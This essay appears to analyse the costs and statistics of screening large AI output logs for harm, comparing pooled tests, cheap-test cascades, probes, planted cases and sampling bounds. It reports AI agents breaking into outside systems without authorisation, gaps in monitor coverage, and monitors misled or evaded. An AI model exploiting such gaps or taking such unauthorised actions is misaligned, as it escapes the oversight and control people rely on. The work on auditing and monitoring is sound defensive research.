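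But 150 words leave fewer than five for each output, and the reviewer can only react to what the model includes. A digest with one line per output would lose less. If each line takes two seconds to read, the digest cuts reading time by at most a factor of 30, which is still more than two-stage pooling achieves at this prevalence. The reviewer can also open only the outputs whose lines look suspicious instead of all 32. In both versions, a harmful output reaches a person only if the model's description reveals the harm, so the digest's sensitivity depends on the model as well as the reviewer.

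## Pooling compared with a cheap test on every output

Pooling saves little on text because the strong reader still has to read every output at least once. A cascade makes that first reading cheaper by running a cheap test on each output separately and passing only the flagged outputs to the strong reader. The cheap test might be a small language model, a keyword search, or a classifier that uses a model's internal features.

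Let c be the cost of a cheap test in units of one strong single test, and let Se₁ and Sp₁ be its sensitivity and specificity. The cost per output is then

c + Se₁·p + (1 − Sp₁)·q

This has the same form as the cost of Dorfman's scheme with errors, except that c replaces 1/m. If a pooled test cost the same at any size, a cheap test at a hundredth of the strong test's price would save as much in the first stage as pools of 100. But in a cascade, a harmful output adds only one test to the second stage, whereas in a pool of 100, the 99 harmless outputs pooled with it are retested too. The cost of a cascade therefore hardly depends on the prevalence. When harm is rare, the cost is close to c + 1 − Sp₁, the price of the cheap test plus its false-alarm rate.

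As in a two-stage pool, a harmful output can be missed at either stage. If the two tests' errors are independent, the overall sensitivity is the product of their sensitivities. Even a perfect strong reader can't find a harmful output that the cheap test has cleared.

### How companies screen large logs

Anthropic used a cascade to search 481 million transcripts for cases in which Claude had broken into outside systems. The first stage scanned for signs of internet access, such as public IP addresses and web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts (1.9%), which Claude then reviewed. Anthropic reports that the search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar severity.

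If a transcript averages 50,000 tokens and reading costs $2 per million tokens, reviewing the flagged transcripts costs about $920,000 and reviewing all of them costs about $48 million. Pooling transcripts of that length could save at most 4%, whereas the scan cut the reading by a factor of 52. The scan suited this search because a model can hardly attack a system on the internet without some address appearing in its transcript. Few harms leave such a clear trace, and if an agent quietly does poor work, there is no string to search for.

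The first scan was much smaller and faster than the later one, but it missed one of the four incidents. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the scan began on 23 July and had identified three incidents by the next day. The fourth, from January, was not found until August. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* says that almost no other developer could run a search as large as the later one.

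Anthropic's routine monitoring has more stages. According to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), its AI monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, or one to two in every thousand. A second automated stage then settles all but about 50 of these flags, which people read. Harmful transcripts missed at this second stage matter as much as those missed by the first monitor. Human reviewers can also make mistakes. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that, in a related review of training environments, staff dismissed some correct flags as false positives, which left flawed environments in use for too long.

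Some traffic doesn't get even a first test. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), ai.rud.is' summary of the company's report, lists how much of Anthropic's internal traffic the monitors covered. They checked all extended-thinking completions from common agent software, 25% of impactful tool calls from common coding agents, 0.2% of other internal traffic with tool use, and about 0.02% of the rest. The UK AI Security Institute's tests of Claude Mythos 5, in which ten runs took unauthorised action on the live internet, were in the category with 0.2% coverage. If the monitor samples runs independently at that rate, it has about a 2% chance of sampling at least one of the ten. Anthropic has since extended its monitoring to most other internal use of agents.

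Anthropic also had to review traffic that its classifiers had never screened. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, about 50,000 contractors produced those exchanges over eleven months, and the fault that disabled the filters also stopped the system from recording flags. Anthropic later ran a classifier based on Claude Sonnet 5 over the transcripts it had kept. Excluding deliberate safety tests, the classifier flagged 62 transcripts, about one for every two million exchanges, and Anthropic found no concerning misuse in them. With so few flags, follow-up took very little work. But the classifier may also have been so strict about what it flagged that it missed harmful exchanges, and the number of flags alone doesn't show whether it did.

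OpenAI's figures are similar in scale. Pistillo and colleagues calculate from its March 2026 account of monitoring internal coding agents that OpenAI escalated between 0.001% and 0.01% of the agents' work for review. That is between a few hundred and several thousand cases in five months, out of tens of millions of tasks.

OpenAI's later search for unintended activity by its agents is much larger. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Alerts Over 100 Organisations About Unauthorised AI Agent Activity* (2026) puts the data at roughly 50 petabytes. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Agent Review Costs Over $500K a Day* (2026), citing the Guardian, puts the cost at more than $500,000 a day. If all of the data were plain text at four bytes per token, it would be about 12.5 quadrillion tokens. Reading it once, even with GPT-6 Luna at ten cents per million tokens, would cost $1.25 billion, or nearly seven years of spending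 at $500,000 a day. Much of the data is probably not text that anyone needs to read, but a review of this size evidently needs a first stage far cheaper than any language model.

### What a cheap first stage gives up

Zhang, Yang and Xu (2026), in *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces*, measured both sides of the tradeoff. Their cheap test is a set of rules that flags risky actions, such as a shell command that matches a set pattern, or sensitive data entering an agent's context before a transfer out of the system. A strong model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, then examines each flagged action and what led up to it. Another copy of the model had rewritten the rules and the audit instructions over five rounds, using cases that earlier versions got wrong.

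They tested the system on 149 recorded runs of agents doing office tasks, 81 of them unsafe.

| Method | Unsafe runs detected | Safe runs flagged | Model audits per run | Tokens per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audit of every action | 81.5% | 11.8% | 8.15 | 47,800 |
| Rules before tuning | 37.0% | 13.2% | 6.64 | 34,000 |
| Rules after tuning | 72.8% | 5.9% | 2.33 | 14,600 |

The tuned rules cut token use by 69% but missed 22 unsafe runs instead of 15. They would cut spending by about 67% if cached input tokens cost a tenth as much as uncached input tokens, and output tokens cost five times as much as uncached input tokens. Because there were only 81 unsafe runs, the drop in the detection rate could be several percentage points larger or smaller.

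The full audit caught ten unsafe runs that the tuned system missed. In five, the rules had skipped the decisive action. Two of those actions were browser clicks, which the log recorded only by element number, so no rule could identify what the agent had clicked, and repeating the test would not help. In the other five, the strong model examined the relevant actions but rated them too mildly. The rules also worked better on the runs used for tuning, where detection reached 95%.

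Anthropic's safeguards sometimes refused the audit requests, mostly for malicious runs, and any auditor who uses a provider's strong model as the reader could have the same problem. Zhang, Yang and Xu counted each refusal as a flag, which seems sensible but means that some flags came from the provider's filter rather than from the reader.

The saving from skipping most individual actions also applies to a monitor that runs while the agent works. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) reports the token use of such monitors. If a monitor rereads the whole history at every message, its token use grows with the square of the number of messages. With 100 messages of equal length, it reads the equivalent of about 50 transcripts. An auditor working from a finished log can read each transcript once, so skipping most actions saves less.

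Cheap tests can also reuse computation that the main model has already done. A linear probe estimates whether a text is harmful from a weighted sum of the model's internal features. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues compared probes with separate classifiers of various sizes on prompts that sought help with biological weapons. Their best cheap probe added about 0.1% to the cost of running the main model and performed about as well as a separate classifier that added 2%. Retraining only the main model's last layer did slightly better than a classifier that added 25%. These costs are illustrative, because the true ones would reveal confidential details of the model.

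Both methods cut compute more than tenfold when used as the first stage of a cascade, without a significant loss of performance. Some cascades did slightly better than the strong classifier alone. Cunningham and colleagues think this happened because the two stages made different errors, so the first stage removed more of the strong classifier's false alarms than of its correct detections.

Dilution also weakened a probe that averaged the features over a whole prompt. The probe did worse than the smallest classifier, and it does badly on long inputs because a few dangerous words have little effect on the average. The better probe scored each token, smoothed the scores over neighbouring tokens and took the maximum. The maximum had also worked better than the average in Liang and Zou's trial with images.

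A probe adds almost no compute, but only if it runs while the model is producing the output. *Representation Transitions Reveal Emerging Safety Risks in Multi-Turn LLM Agents* (2026) describes a probe-based monitor that adds one vector of 4,096 numbers to an eight-billion-parameter model. The monitor needs only one extra vector multiplication per check when it is built into the agent, but it has to process the whole conversation again when it runs separately. An auditor with only stored text would have to do the same, so companies should probably save probe scores when they log an output.

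Training the probe also costs money. *Doomed from the Start* (2026), which uses probes to stop failing agents early, divides the one-time cost of the data by the net saving per case to find how many cases it takes to recover that cost. If the strong reader labels 70,000 examples, about as many as Cunningham and colleagues used, and the cascade saves 97% of the cost of a strong test on each output, the savings cover the labeling cost after about 72,000 outputs. Finding harmful examples is harder than labeling them. At a prevalence of one in 100,000, a random sample of 70,000 would probably contain at most one, which is a good reason to generate examples artificially, as Cunningham and colleagues did.

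None of their tests involved attackers who knew about the probes. A user who learns to fool the cheap test avoids the strong one, so a cascade could be much weaker against deliberate misuse than these results suggest. The strong stage can also fail. Anthropic found that new monitors that read a model's reasoning would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the reasoning led the monitors to treat the systems under attack as simulated. The cyber classifiers that ship with Claude Fable 5 would have blocked it.

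### One audit costed four ways

The following example puts the methods side by side. All of its figures are assumptions, though the prices match current ones:

- The log holds 100 million outputs of 500 tokens each. Of these, 1,000 are harmful, so p is 0.00001.
- The instructions are cached and cost as much as 200 ordinary tokens. Verdicts cost nothing.
- The strong reader has a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.99, for pools of any size as well as for single outputs.
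- The cheap test costs a hundredth as much and has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.98.
- All errors are independent.

The strong reader costs $5 per million tokens, OpenAI's batch price for GPT-6 Astra, so a single test of 700 tokens with it costs 0.35 cents. GPT-6 Luna's price is exactly a hundredth of Astra's. The accuracy figures don't describe either model.

| Method | Cost | Harmful outputs found | False alarms left |
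|---|---|---|---|
| Strong reader on every output | $350,000 | 950 | 1,000,000 |
| Pools of 174 in one prompt, then single tests | $255,000 | 902 | 12,000 |
| Nested pools of 1,850 and 50, if every test cost the same | $630 | 857 | 700 |
| Cascade | $10,500 | 855 | 20,000 |

In the cascade, the cheap test costs $3,500, and strong tests of the two million outputs it flags cost $7,000. If the auditor instead spent that $10,500 on strong tests of a random 3% of the log, they would find about 29 harmful outputs.

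Putting each pool in one prompt saves only 27% compared with reading everything, because 500 of the 700 tokens in a single test are the output itself. Pool size makes little difference, and pools of 32 would cost less than 1% more. Pooling this way finds about 47 more harmful outputs than the cascade, at an extra cost of roughly $5,100 each.

A less strict cheap test would probably be a better way than pooling to find the harmful outputs that a stricter one misses. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (2026) compares many models as monitors and finds that those with fewer misses often raise more false alarms. A single model with an adjustable threshold has the same trade-off. If the auditor lowers the threshold until the cheap test has a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.90, the cascade finds 902 harmful outputs, as many as the pools, for $38,500. The cascade would cost as much as the pools only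 if the cheap test flagged about 72% of the log.

The nested pools use by far the least compute, but no known reader of text can judge 1,850 outputs with the compute needed for one. To match the cascade, a real pooled test would have to cut the compute used for reading by a factor of more than 33. Merging features after a fifth of a network's layers cuts it by a factor of at most five. Ready-made summaries of 25 tokens come closest, with a factor of 28, which falls short even before any follow-up. Dilution would be another disadvantage of the pools, and the cascade avoids it by judging each output separately.

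Checking the remaining flags by hand can cost more than running the models. If a person spends a minute on each flag, at 50 cents a minute, checking the roughly one million false alarms from running the strong model on every output adds $500,000. That brings the total to about $850,000, compared with $261,000 for pools in one prompt and $21,000 for the cascade. The looser cascade leaves 100,000 false alarms and costs about $89,000 in all, about a third as much as the pools.

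If errors aren't independent, the cascade might find between 850 and 900 harmful outputs. It finds 900 if the cheap test also misses everything the strong reader would miss, and 850 if the two never miss the same output.

### Where the ranking changes

The next table repeats the comparison at other prevalences, with near-optimal pool sizes. Costs are in units of one strong single test per output.

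| Prevalence | Two-stage pools in one prompt | Three-stage nested pools at constant cost | Cascade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 0.73 | 0.0018 | 0.030 |
| 0.0001 | 0.73 | 0.0071 | 0.030 |
| 0.001 | 0.76 | 0.030 | 0.031 |
| 0.01 | 0.83 | 0.13 | 0.039 |
| 0.1 | 1.05 | 0.55 | 0.118 |

The cascade and the nested pools find almost the same share of harmful outputs, so their costs can be compared directly. Their costs are equal at a prevalence of about 0.001. Above that, the cascade, which runs a cheap test on every output, costs less than the pools even if a pooled test costs the same at any size. Below it, these idealised pools cost less because they can keep growing, while the cascade's cost still includes one cheap test per output and its false alarms.

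*StepShield* (2026) also found that prevalence had little effect in a real cascade, which checks an agent's steps. Simple rules settle 74% of the steps at no cost, and a language model judges the rest at $0.0003 each. As the share of rogue behaviour rose from 1% to 20%, the share of steps sent to the model rose only from 25.1% to 26.9%.

Whether the cascade's misses are acceptable depends partly on prevalence. In the example, reading every output finds 95 more harmful outputs than the cascade, at about $3,600 each, excluding the cost of checking the flags. If harm were a hundred times more common, the same extra spending would find 9,500 more, at about $36 each. An auditor who faces a fairly common and serious harm may well prefer to read everything.

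The cost of a cascade depends more on the cheap test's specificity than on prevalence. The cascade in the example costs about $3,900 at 99.9% specificity, mostly for the cheap test itself, and $38,500 at 90%, nearly all for following up false alarms. Anthropic's monitors flag one or two transcripts in a thousand, which suggests that a specificity well above 98% is achievable, although their sensitivity may be below 0.90. A cascade would be cheaper than even the $630 nested design if it used a probe that costs 0.1% as much as a strong test and flags fewer than one harmless output in 1,250.

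The ranking also changes if the strong reader's false alarms come from a fixed 1% of harmless outputs, and the cascade then costs less than every pooled design. Most pools of 174 test positive, so screening with one prompt per pool costs 50% more than reading every output individually. Smaller pools bring the cost back down to about $287,000. Nested pools are affected more, and even the best idealised design, with a constant cost per test, costs about $42,000. The cascade still costs $10,500, because each output that triggers a false alarm wastes at most one strong test and doesn't lead to extra tests of other outputs.

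### Using both

A cascade leaves about 98 million outputs that only the cheap test has judged, and 100 of them are harmful. Running those 98 million through the strong reader in pools of 174 would cost about $249,000 and find 90 of the 100, bringing the total to 945 found for about $260,000. That is only five fewer than reading every output singly for $350,000, and 43 more than pooling the whole log for about $260,000. A cascade followed by pools is therefore a good method for an auditor who is determined to have a strong model read every output.

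But pooling the outputs that the cheap test passed works only if the strong reader recognises the harmful ones among them. It also costs about $2,800 per harmful output found, while lowering the cheap test's threshold finds another 47 for about $600 each. An auditor should probably lower the threshold first and pool the remaining outputs only if missing a harmful one would have very serious consequences.

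Pooling inside the cascade isn't worthwhile. Putting several outputs in each cheap prompt could save at most $1,000, since the first stage costs only $3,500 in total. Pooling the two million flagged outputs before they go to the strong reader would save about $1,800, but the extra test would miss another 43 harmful outputs, a saving of only about $42 per additional miss.

Another way to reduce reading is to group similar outputs and read only one from each group. *Scaling Up LLM Reviews for Google Ads Content Moderation* (Google, 2024) describes a system that does this for a collection of ads too large for a language model to read in full. The system filters the ads, removes duplicates and clusters the rest by similarity. A language model then reviews one ad from each cluster, and its verdict is applied to the others. The system cut the number of reviews by more than a factor of 1,000 and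 found about twice as many violating ads as an earlier system without a language model.

A cluster resembles a pool, but the reviewer reads only one member, so the cost doesn't grow with the cluster's size. In the worked example, embedding all the outputs would cost about $1,000 at OpenAI's lowest price. With clusters of 1,000, strong tests on the representatives would add $350. The audit would find about 95% of the harmful outputs if they were near-copies that filled a few clusters. But if each were in a different cluster, a randomly chosen representative would have a one-in-a-thousand chance of being the harmful one, and the audit would find about one of the 1,000 harmful outputs. This is the worst case in Hwang's model of dilution.

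Ads suit the method because advertisers reuse the same material with small changes. Agent transcripts can look alike even when only some of them contain harmful actions. The UK AI Security Institute ran a single cybersecurity challenge 122 times, and ten of those runs took unauthorised action on the live internet. An auditor who clustered the runs by task and read one at random would have had an 8% chance of picking one of the ten, and would have needed to read 31 runs for a 95% chance of including at least one.

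A wrong verdict also spreads to the whole cluster. At a specificity of 99%, the strong reader would wrongly flag about 1,000 of the 100,000 representatives, and with them about a million outputs. The auditor can prevent most of this by testing a second member before flagging a cluster. The cheap test can help reduce misses. If it scores every output first, the auditor can test the most suspicious member of each cluster instead of a typical one. This brings the total cost to about $4,900, less than half that of the cascade. But it still finds at most one harmful output in a mixed cluster unless the auditor then tests every member, and it finds none if a harmless member scores highest.

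## What a finished screen shows about the outputs it cleared

The cascade in the costed example found 855 harmful outputs in a log of 100 million and missed 145. We know how many it missed only because the example set the true number at 1,000. An auditor of a real log wouldn't know the true number, and would have to estimate the misses by reading some of the cleared outputs or testing the screen on cases with known answers.

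### Reading a random sample

Suppose a share r of the cleared outputs is harmful. If an auditor reads n cleared outputs at random and labels each one correctly, the chance of finding nothing harmful is (1 − r)^n, or about e^(−rn). This is 5% when rn is about 3. An auditor who finds nothing harmful can therefore say with 95% confidence that r is at most about 3/n.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) credit the formula to Hanley and apply it to series of more than 30 patients. They recommend it to surgeons, some of whom were claiming that their keyhole operations had caused no deaths or complications. Lawyers who search large document collections for evidence run a similar check, called an elusion test, on the documents they have set aside.

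To show that at most one in a million cleared outputs is harmful, the auditor must read three million of them and find no harmful ones. With the strong reader from the costed example, at 0.35 cents per output, this costs $10,500, as much as the whole cascade. A log of 100 million outputs could still contain up to 100 missed harmful ones, so the auditor could claim only that the cascade had found at least 90% of the harmful outputs.

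In that example, 145 harmful outputs are among the cleared ones. A check that reads three million cleared outputs would find about four of them on average, and would find none only about 1% of the time. If it found four, the best estimate would be 133 missed outputs, with a 95% upper limit of about 305. The estimated overall sensitivity would then be 87%, and the auditor could be confident only that it was above 74%.

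The check is even less informative when the screen has found few harmful outputs. If it found 20, showing that it caught at least 90% requires ruling out three or more misses. A sample with no harmful outputs does this with 95% confidence only if it covers about 63% of the cleared outputs.

Pooling doesn't reduce the number of outputs the auditor must sample. If n pools of m outputs all test negative and the tests never miss anything, the bound is 3/(nm). The auditor runs fewer tests, but the pools must still contain three million outputs in total.

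### When the reader of the sample also errs

By a formula in *Noisy but Valid* (2026), a reader with sensitivity Se and no false alarms flags outputs at a rate of Se·r, where r is the true rate of harmful outputs. If it reads n outputs and flags none, the rule of three bounds r at 3/(n·Se). A bound of one in a million therefore requires three million clean readings at perfect sensitivity, about 3.2 million at 0.95, and six million at 0.5.

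The bound depends on the reader's sensitivity to harmful outputs that the screen missed, which may be much lower than its usual sensitivity. In the cascade, the cheap test missed 100 of the 145 and the strong reader missed the other 45. If the strong reader always misses the same outputs, it can recognise none of those 45 and only 95 of the other 100 when it reads the sample. Its effective sensitivity is then 0.66, and the bound takes about 4.6 million readings. On the same assumption, if the screen had used this reader at every stage, the reader would find no harmful outputs in the sample, however many outputs it read. The auditor should therefore use a different reader for the check. People would be the most independent choice, but at a minute per output they would need 50,000 hours to read three million.

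At a specificity of 99%, three million readings produce about 30,000 false alarms, give or take about 170. A harm rate of one in a million adds only three real finds, too few to detect by subtracting the expected number of false alarms, so someone has to examine every flag. At 50 cents each, that costs another $15,000.

### Planting known cases

It takes much less work to add known harmful outputs to the log before the screen starts and count how many it finds. If the auditor plants 1,000 and the screen finds 855, its overall sensitivity is about 85.5%, give or take 2.2 percentage points. That margin of error depends on the number of planted cases, not on how rare real harm is. Because the planted outputs go through the whole screen, the count reflects misses that compound from stage to stage, and the auditor doesn't need to assume that errors are independent.

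The rule of three also applies to planted cases. If the screen finds all of 300 planted cases, its sensitivity to such cases is at least 99%, with 95% confidence. A test with only a few cases proves little. Anthropic's search of 481 million transcripts found all four known incidents again, but a search that misses half of all such incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time.

Planted cases must go through every step real outputs go through, including keyword filters and any sorting by account. The auditor should also scatter them thinly enough that a pool seldom contains two, because a pool with two harmful outputs is easier to catch. Human reviewers shouldn't know which cases are planted, and the auditor must remove the planted cases before reporting any totals.

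The main objection is that planted cases may be easier to find than real ones. An auditor can only plant outputs already known to be harmful, and many of these are known because some reader caught them. Suppose a screen finds 95% of planted cases but only 60% of real ones. If the log holds 1,000 real harmful outputs, the screen finds 600. The auditor divides 600 by 0.95 and concludes that the screen missed about 32, when it actually missed 400.

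A similar problem arises when AI models are used as judges. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) corrects a judge's raw scores using its sensitivity and specificity on human-labelled cases. The paper shows that the correction can remain unbiased even when those cases differ in distribution from the ones under evaluation. A planted set may therefore contain a far higher share of harmful cases than the log does. But the correction requires the judge to have the same sensitivity and specificity on both sets, so it does not protect against planted harmful cases being easier to detect than those in the log.

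*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) finds that such a mismatch affects the corrected rate in proportion to 1/J, where J is Se + Sp − 1. This factor is about 1.06 for a reader with a J of 0.94 and 5 for a poor reader with a J of 0.2. The paper also warns against using one set of calibration cases to compare two models, because the judge may recognise one model's failures less reliably. Harmful outputs from last year's model may therefore be a poor test of a screen for this year's model.

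The auditor can reduce the problem by planting cases that were found in some other way, such as through user complaints. The auditor can also check a random sample to see whether the planted cases were too easy. In the example with 400 misses, an auditor relying on the planted cases would expect about one harmful output in a random sample of three million from a log of 100 million, but a good reader would find about 12.

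### What agreement can't show

Chang and Zhang (2026), in *Multi-Agent Screening*, prove that agreement among several AI reviewers can't replace these two checks, even with unlimited data. Models built in similar ways tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose every reviewer treats a certain coded request for a weapon as harmless small talk. The reviewers would give the same verdicts if it really were small talk, so an auditor can't tell the two cases apart from the verdicts, however many reviewers share the blind spot.

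Chang and Zhang work through an example in which three AI reviewers select 200 of 1,000 submitted papers and human experts accept 120 of those. The experts' verdicts show that 60% of the selected papers were good. But any number of the 800 rejected papers could also have been good, so the reviewers may have found anywhere from 13% to 100% of the good ones.

Knowing which reviewer found each output lowers only the upper end of this range. Suppose one reviewer alone found *a* harmful outputs, a second alone found *b*, and both found *c*. If they found outputs independently, they both missed about *ab/c*. If each was more likely to find an output that the other found, they missed more. In the example, each of the three reviewers alone found 30 of the accepted papers, and each pair found six that the third reviewer didn't. The reviewers therefore missed at least 30 × 30/6 = 150 good papers and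 found at most 44% of them.

Two reviewers of a log might find 700 harmful outputs in common, with 90 found only by the first and 60 only by the second. The formula then gives a minimum of about eight missed outputs. Close agreement lowers this minimum but not the maximum, because the counts would be the same if there were another 500 harmful outputs that neither reviewer could detect.

To estimate how many were missed without making assumptions about the reviewers, someone has to judge items that none of them selected. In the example, reading 192 of the 800 rejected papers is enough to estimate the number of missed good papers to within 50, with 95% confidence. The required sample doesn't grow with the number of reviewers. A fourth reviewer like the first three would find at most 30 more good papers on average, and the total would be as uncertain as before.

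### When the rate is the aim

An auditor who only wants to know how common harm is can stop after one round of random pools and use the same estimate as for a first batch. If tests never err, setting the chance of a negative pool, (1 − p)^m, equal to the observed share, 1 − x, gives

p = 1 − (1 − x)^(1/m)

where x is the share of positive pools. The chance of a positive result always rises with p, so this share is enough and the auditor doesn't need to split any pool. A study of virus infection in ticks, *Prevalence of tick borne encephalitis virus in tick nymphs*, compares this formula with a cruder method that counts each positive pool as one infected tick. The cruder method is reasonable only when pools seldom contain two positives.

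The table shows how precisely 1,000 tests estimate p when p = 0.001 and every test result is correct. The typical error is one standard error, as a share of p.

| Design | Outputs read | Typical error | Single tests needed for the same precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 single outputs | 1,000 | 100% | 1,000 |
| 1,000 pools of 32 | 32,000 | 18% | 31,500 |
| 1,000 pools of 1,590 | 1,590,000 | 4% | 650,000 |

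The largest pools are by far the best if every test costs the same, but they are wasteful if the auditor pays for reading, because they require reading 2.4 times as many outputs as single tests would for the same precision. With 500-token outputs and cached instructions, the best pools hold about 28 outputs and cost about 27% less than single tests.

With the earlier formula for how often pools test positive when tests err, the estimate becomes

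p = 1 − [(Se − x)/(Se + Sp − 1)]^(1/m)

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2013), in *Improved Confidence Intervals of a Small Probability from Pooled Testing with Misclassification*, applied this formula to HIV tests on 50,364 newborns in Manhattan, which they grouped into pools afterward. With pools of five, raising the assumed specificity from 99% to 99.5% increased the estimated prevalence by about 0.1 percentage points, from roughly 1.4% to 1.5%. Raising the assumed sensitivity from 95% to 99.9% lowered it by only 0.08 points.

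Specificity matters more when harm is rarer. By the variance formula that Lee and colleagues use, testing a reader with 99% specificity on 10,000 known harmless outputs leaves a standard error of about 0.1 percentage points in a rate estimated from single outputs, which is as large as the rate itself when prevalence is 0.1%. An auditor who is unsure of the specificity may therefore want to open a random sample of the positive pools to see how many are false alarms.

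The textbook 95% interval around the estimate adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors. In simulations by Liu and colleagues with ten pools and a prevalence of 0.001, this interval contained the true value as little as 41% of the time. Four alternatives, including the Wilson and Clopper–Pearson intervals, contained it at least 90% of the time. The auditor calculates one of these alternative intervals for the share of positive pools and converts each end into a value of p.

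### Pool sizes when error rates are uncertain

Huang and colleagues recommend pools of three sizes for an auditor who knows neither the sensitivity nor the specificity. They work out the best allocation of 3,000 tests for a chlamydia survey with a prevalence of 7%, a sensitivity of 93%, a specificity of 96% and a maximum pool size of 61. When only the prevalence matters, 393 tests go to single samples, 1,884 to pools of 16 and 723 to pools of 61. Spreading the tests evenly over three to six equally spaced sizes is at most 55% as efficient.

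The best design depends on the values it is meant to estimate, so the investigator has to guess them first. Huang and colleagues find that efficiency stays at around 80% or more if the guessed prevalence is between 4% and 10% and the guessed sensitivity is below 100%. Efficiency can drop to about 60% if the guessed prevalence is 1%.

Yeh and colleagues add a cost that rises with pool size and has the same form, a + b·m. As b rises from 0 to 20% and then 80% of the cost of a single test, the middle pool shrinks from 16 to 10 and then 7. The 20% case matches 500-token outputs with full-price instructions.

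These designs don't transfer easily to a log. The largest pools reveal the sensitivity only because they almost certainly contain a positive. At a prevalence of 0.0001, a pool would need about 30,000 outputs to have even a 95% chance of containing one. Dilution would also lower the sensitivity in such a large pool. *A methodology for deriving the sensitivity of pooled testing* finds that designs that ignore dilution give badly biased estimates of prevalence. An auditor would do better to measure sensitivity with planted cases, in pools of the size the survey will use.

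### Weighted sampling

Pooling treats all outputs alike, whereas weighted sampling, which Pinterest uses for its daily estimates, is more likely to select outputs with high risk scores and corrects for this afterwards. A harmful output that had a 1 in 2 chance of selection counts as two, and one that had a 1 in 200 chance counts as 200. The estimate is unbiased even if the scores are poor, as long as every output has some chance of selection.

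In the earlier classifier example, 900 of the 1,000 harmful outputs in a log of a million were among the 10,000 most suspicious. A uniform random sample of 10,000 contains about 10 harmful outputs and gives an estimate of the total with a typical error of 32%. If the auditor instead takes half of the sample from the most suspicious outputs, the sample contains about 450 harmful outputs and the error falls to 14%. This sample has 45 times as many harmful outputs but is only as precise as a uniform sample five times its size. Nearly all the remaining error comes from the 100 harmful outputs that the classifier scored as safe. Taking only about 2,200 of the 10,000 readings from the most suspicious outputs and the rest from elsewhere lowers the error to about 12.5%.

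Dobi and colleagues report that risk scores raised the share of violating posts in Pinterest's samples six- to 11-fold. Their metric weights each post by how often users saw it, so it measures exposure to harm rather than the share of posts that break the rules. With 10,000 to 100,000 labels a day, depending on the policy, they can typically detect changes of 5–6.5% between consecutive weekly averages. Changing the classifier should not change the estimate beyond sampling error, which they check by running the old and new scores side by side.

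Dobi and colleagues found that in many policy areas, daily variation came less from sampling than from shifts in topic and from how the labelling model applied the policy, so more labels don't always help. They send a random part of each day's sample to human reviewers and regularly retest the model on expert-labelled cases.

For an auditor who pays by the token, weighted sampling usually beats pooling because it reduces the number of outputs to read. It works less well for bounding the number of harmful outputs missed. If none of the 5,000 outputs read outside the suspicious band is harmful, as happens about 60% of the time in the example, the upper bound from the rule of three is still nearly 600 harmful outputs there.

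### The log and the model

Even a perfect count of the harmful outputs in a log covers only the replies the model gave. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same request can get a safe reply once and a harmful one later. The rate in a log is a fair estimate of the average risk over the requests that users sent, but it doesn't show how that risk is distributed among them. A hundred harmful replies in a million could come from 100 requests that always get a harmful reply, or from a million requests that each have a 1 in 10,000 chance of getting one. Blocking the 100 requests that got harmful replies would remove the risk in the first case but barely reduce it in the second.

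Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, sent 313 harmful requests to five small open models. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose the most likely next word, 1.6% of the requests got a harmful answer. When it answered each request 10,000 times with random sampling, 74% got at least one. For Olmo-3-7B, the most cautious of the five, the share rose from 0.3% to 18%. An automated judge classified the replies, and its errors could account for part of the increase. A judge that wrongly flags one harmless reply in 10,000 would flag at least one reply to about 63% of requests even if every reply were safe.

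Sampling each request 10,000 times is expensive, so Angell and colleagues use importance sampling. They alter the model's internal activations to make harmful replies more likely, sample from the altered model, and weight each harmful reply by

(probability under the original model) / (probability under the altered model)

The average weight, counting harmless replies as zero, estimates how often the original model would produce harm. If half of the altered model's replies are harmful and the original is 5,000 times less likely to write each of them, the estimate is one in 10,000. Angell and colleagues report that 500 samples are enough to estimate a probability that small. If 500 ordinary samples contained no harmful reply, the rule of three would give only an upper bound of 0.6%.

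They also reworded each request 25 times without trying to trick the model. For a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the most harmful rewording raised Phi-4's estimated probability of a harmful reply from about one in a million to 19%. A log containing only the original wording would therefore be a poor guide to the risk from other wordings. Estimates from 30% of the reworded requests predicted the worst risks among the other 70% well, but the random split probably put versions of the same request in both parts, which makes prediction easier.

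The method requires access to the model's weights, so an outside auditor can't use it on most commercial models. It has also been tried only on single replies from small models that don't reason before answering. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, studied a related problem in which the input is random and the model always picks its most likely next token. In models of one to four layers, they estimated probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000 with about 65,000 runs of the model. Importance sampling did best, but they point out that it has to find examples of the rare output. If the search never reaches the inputs that trigger a failure, the estimate will be close to zero no matter how often those inputs occur in use.
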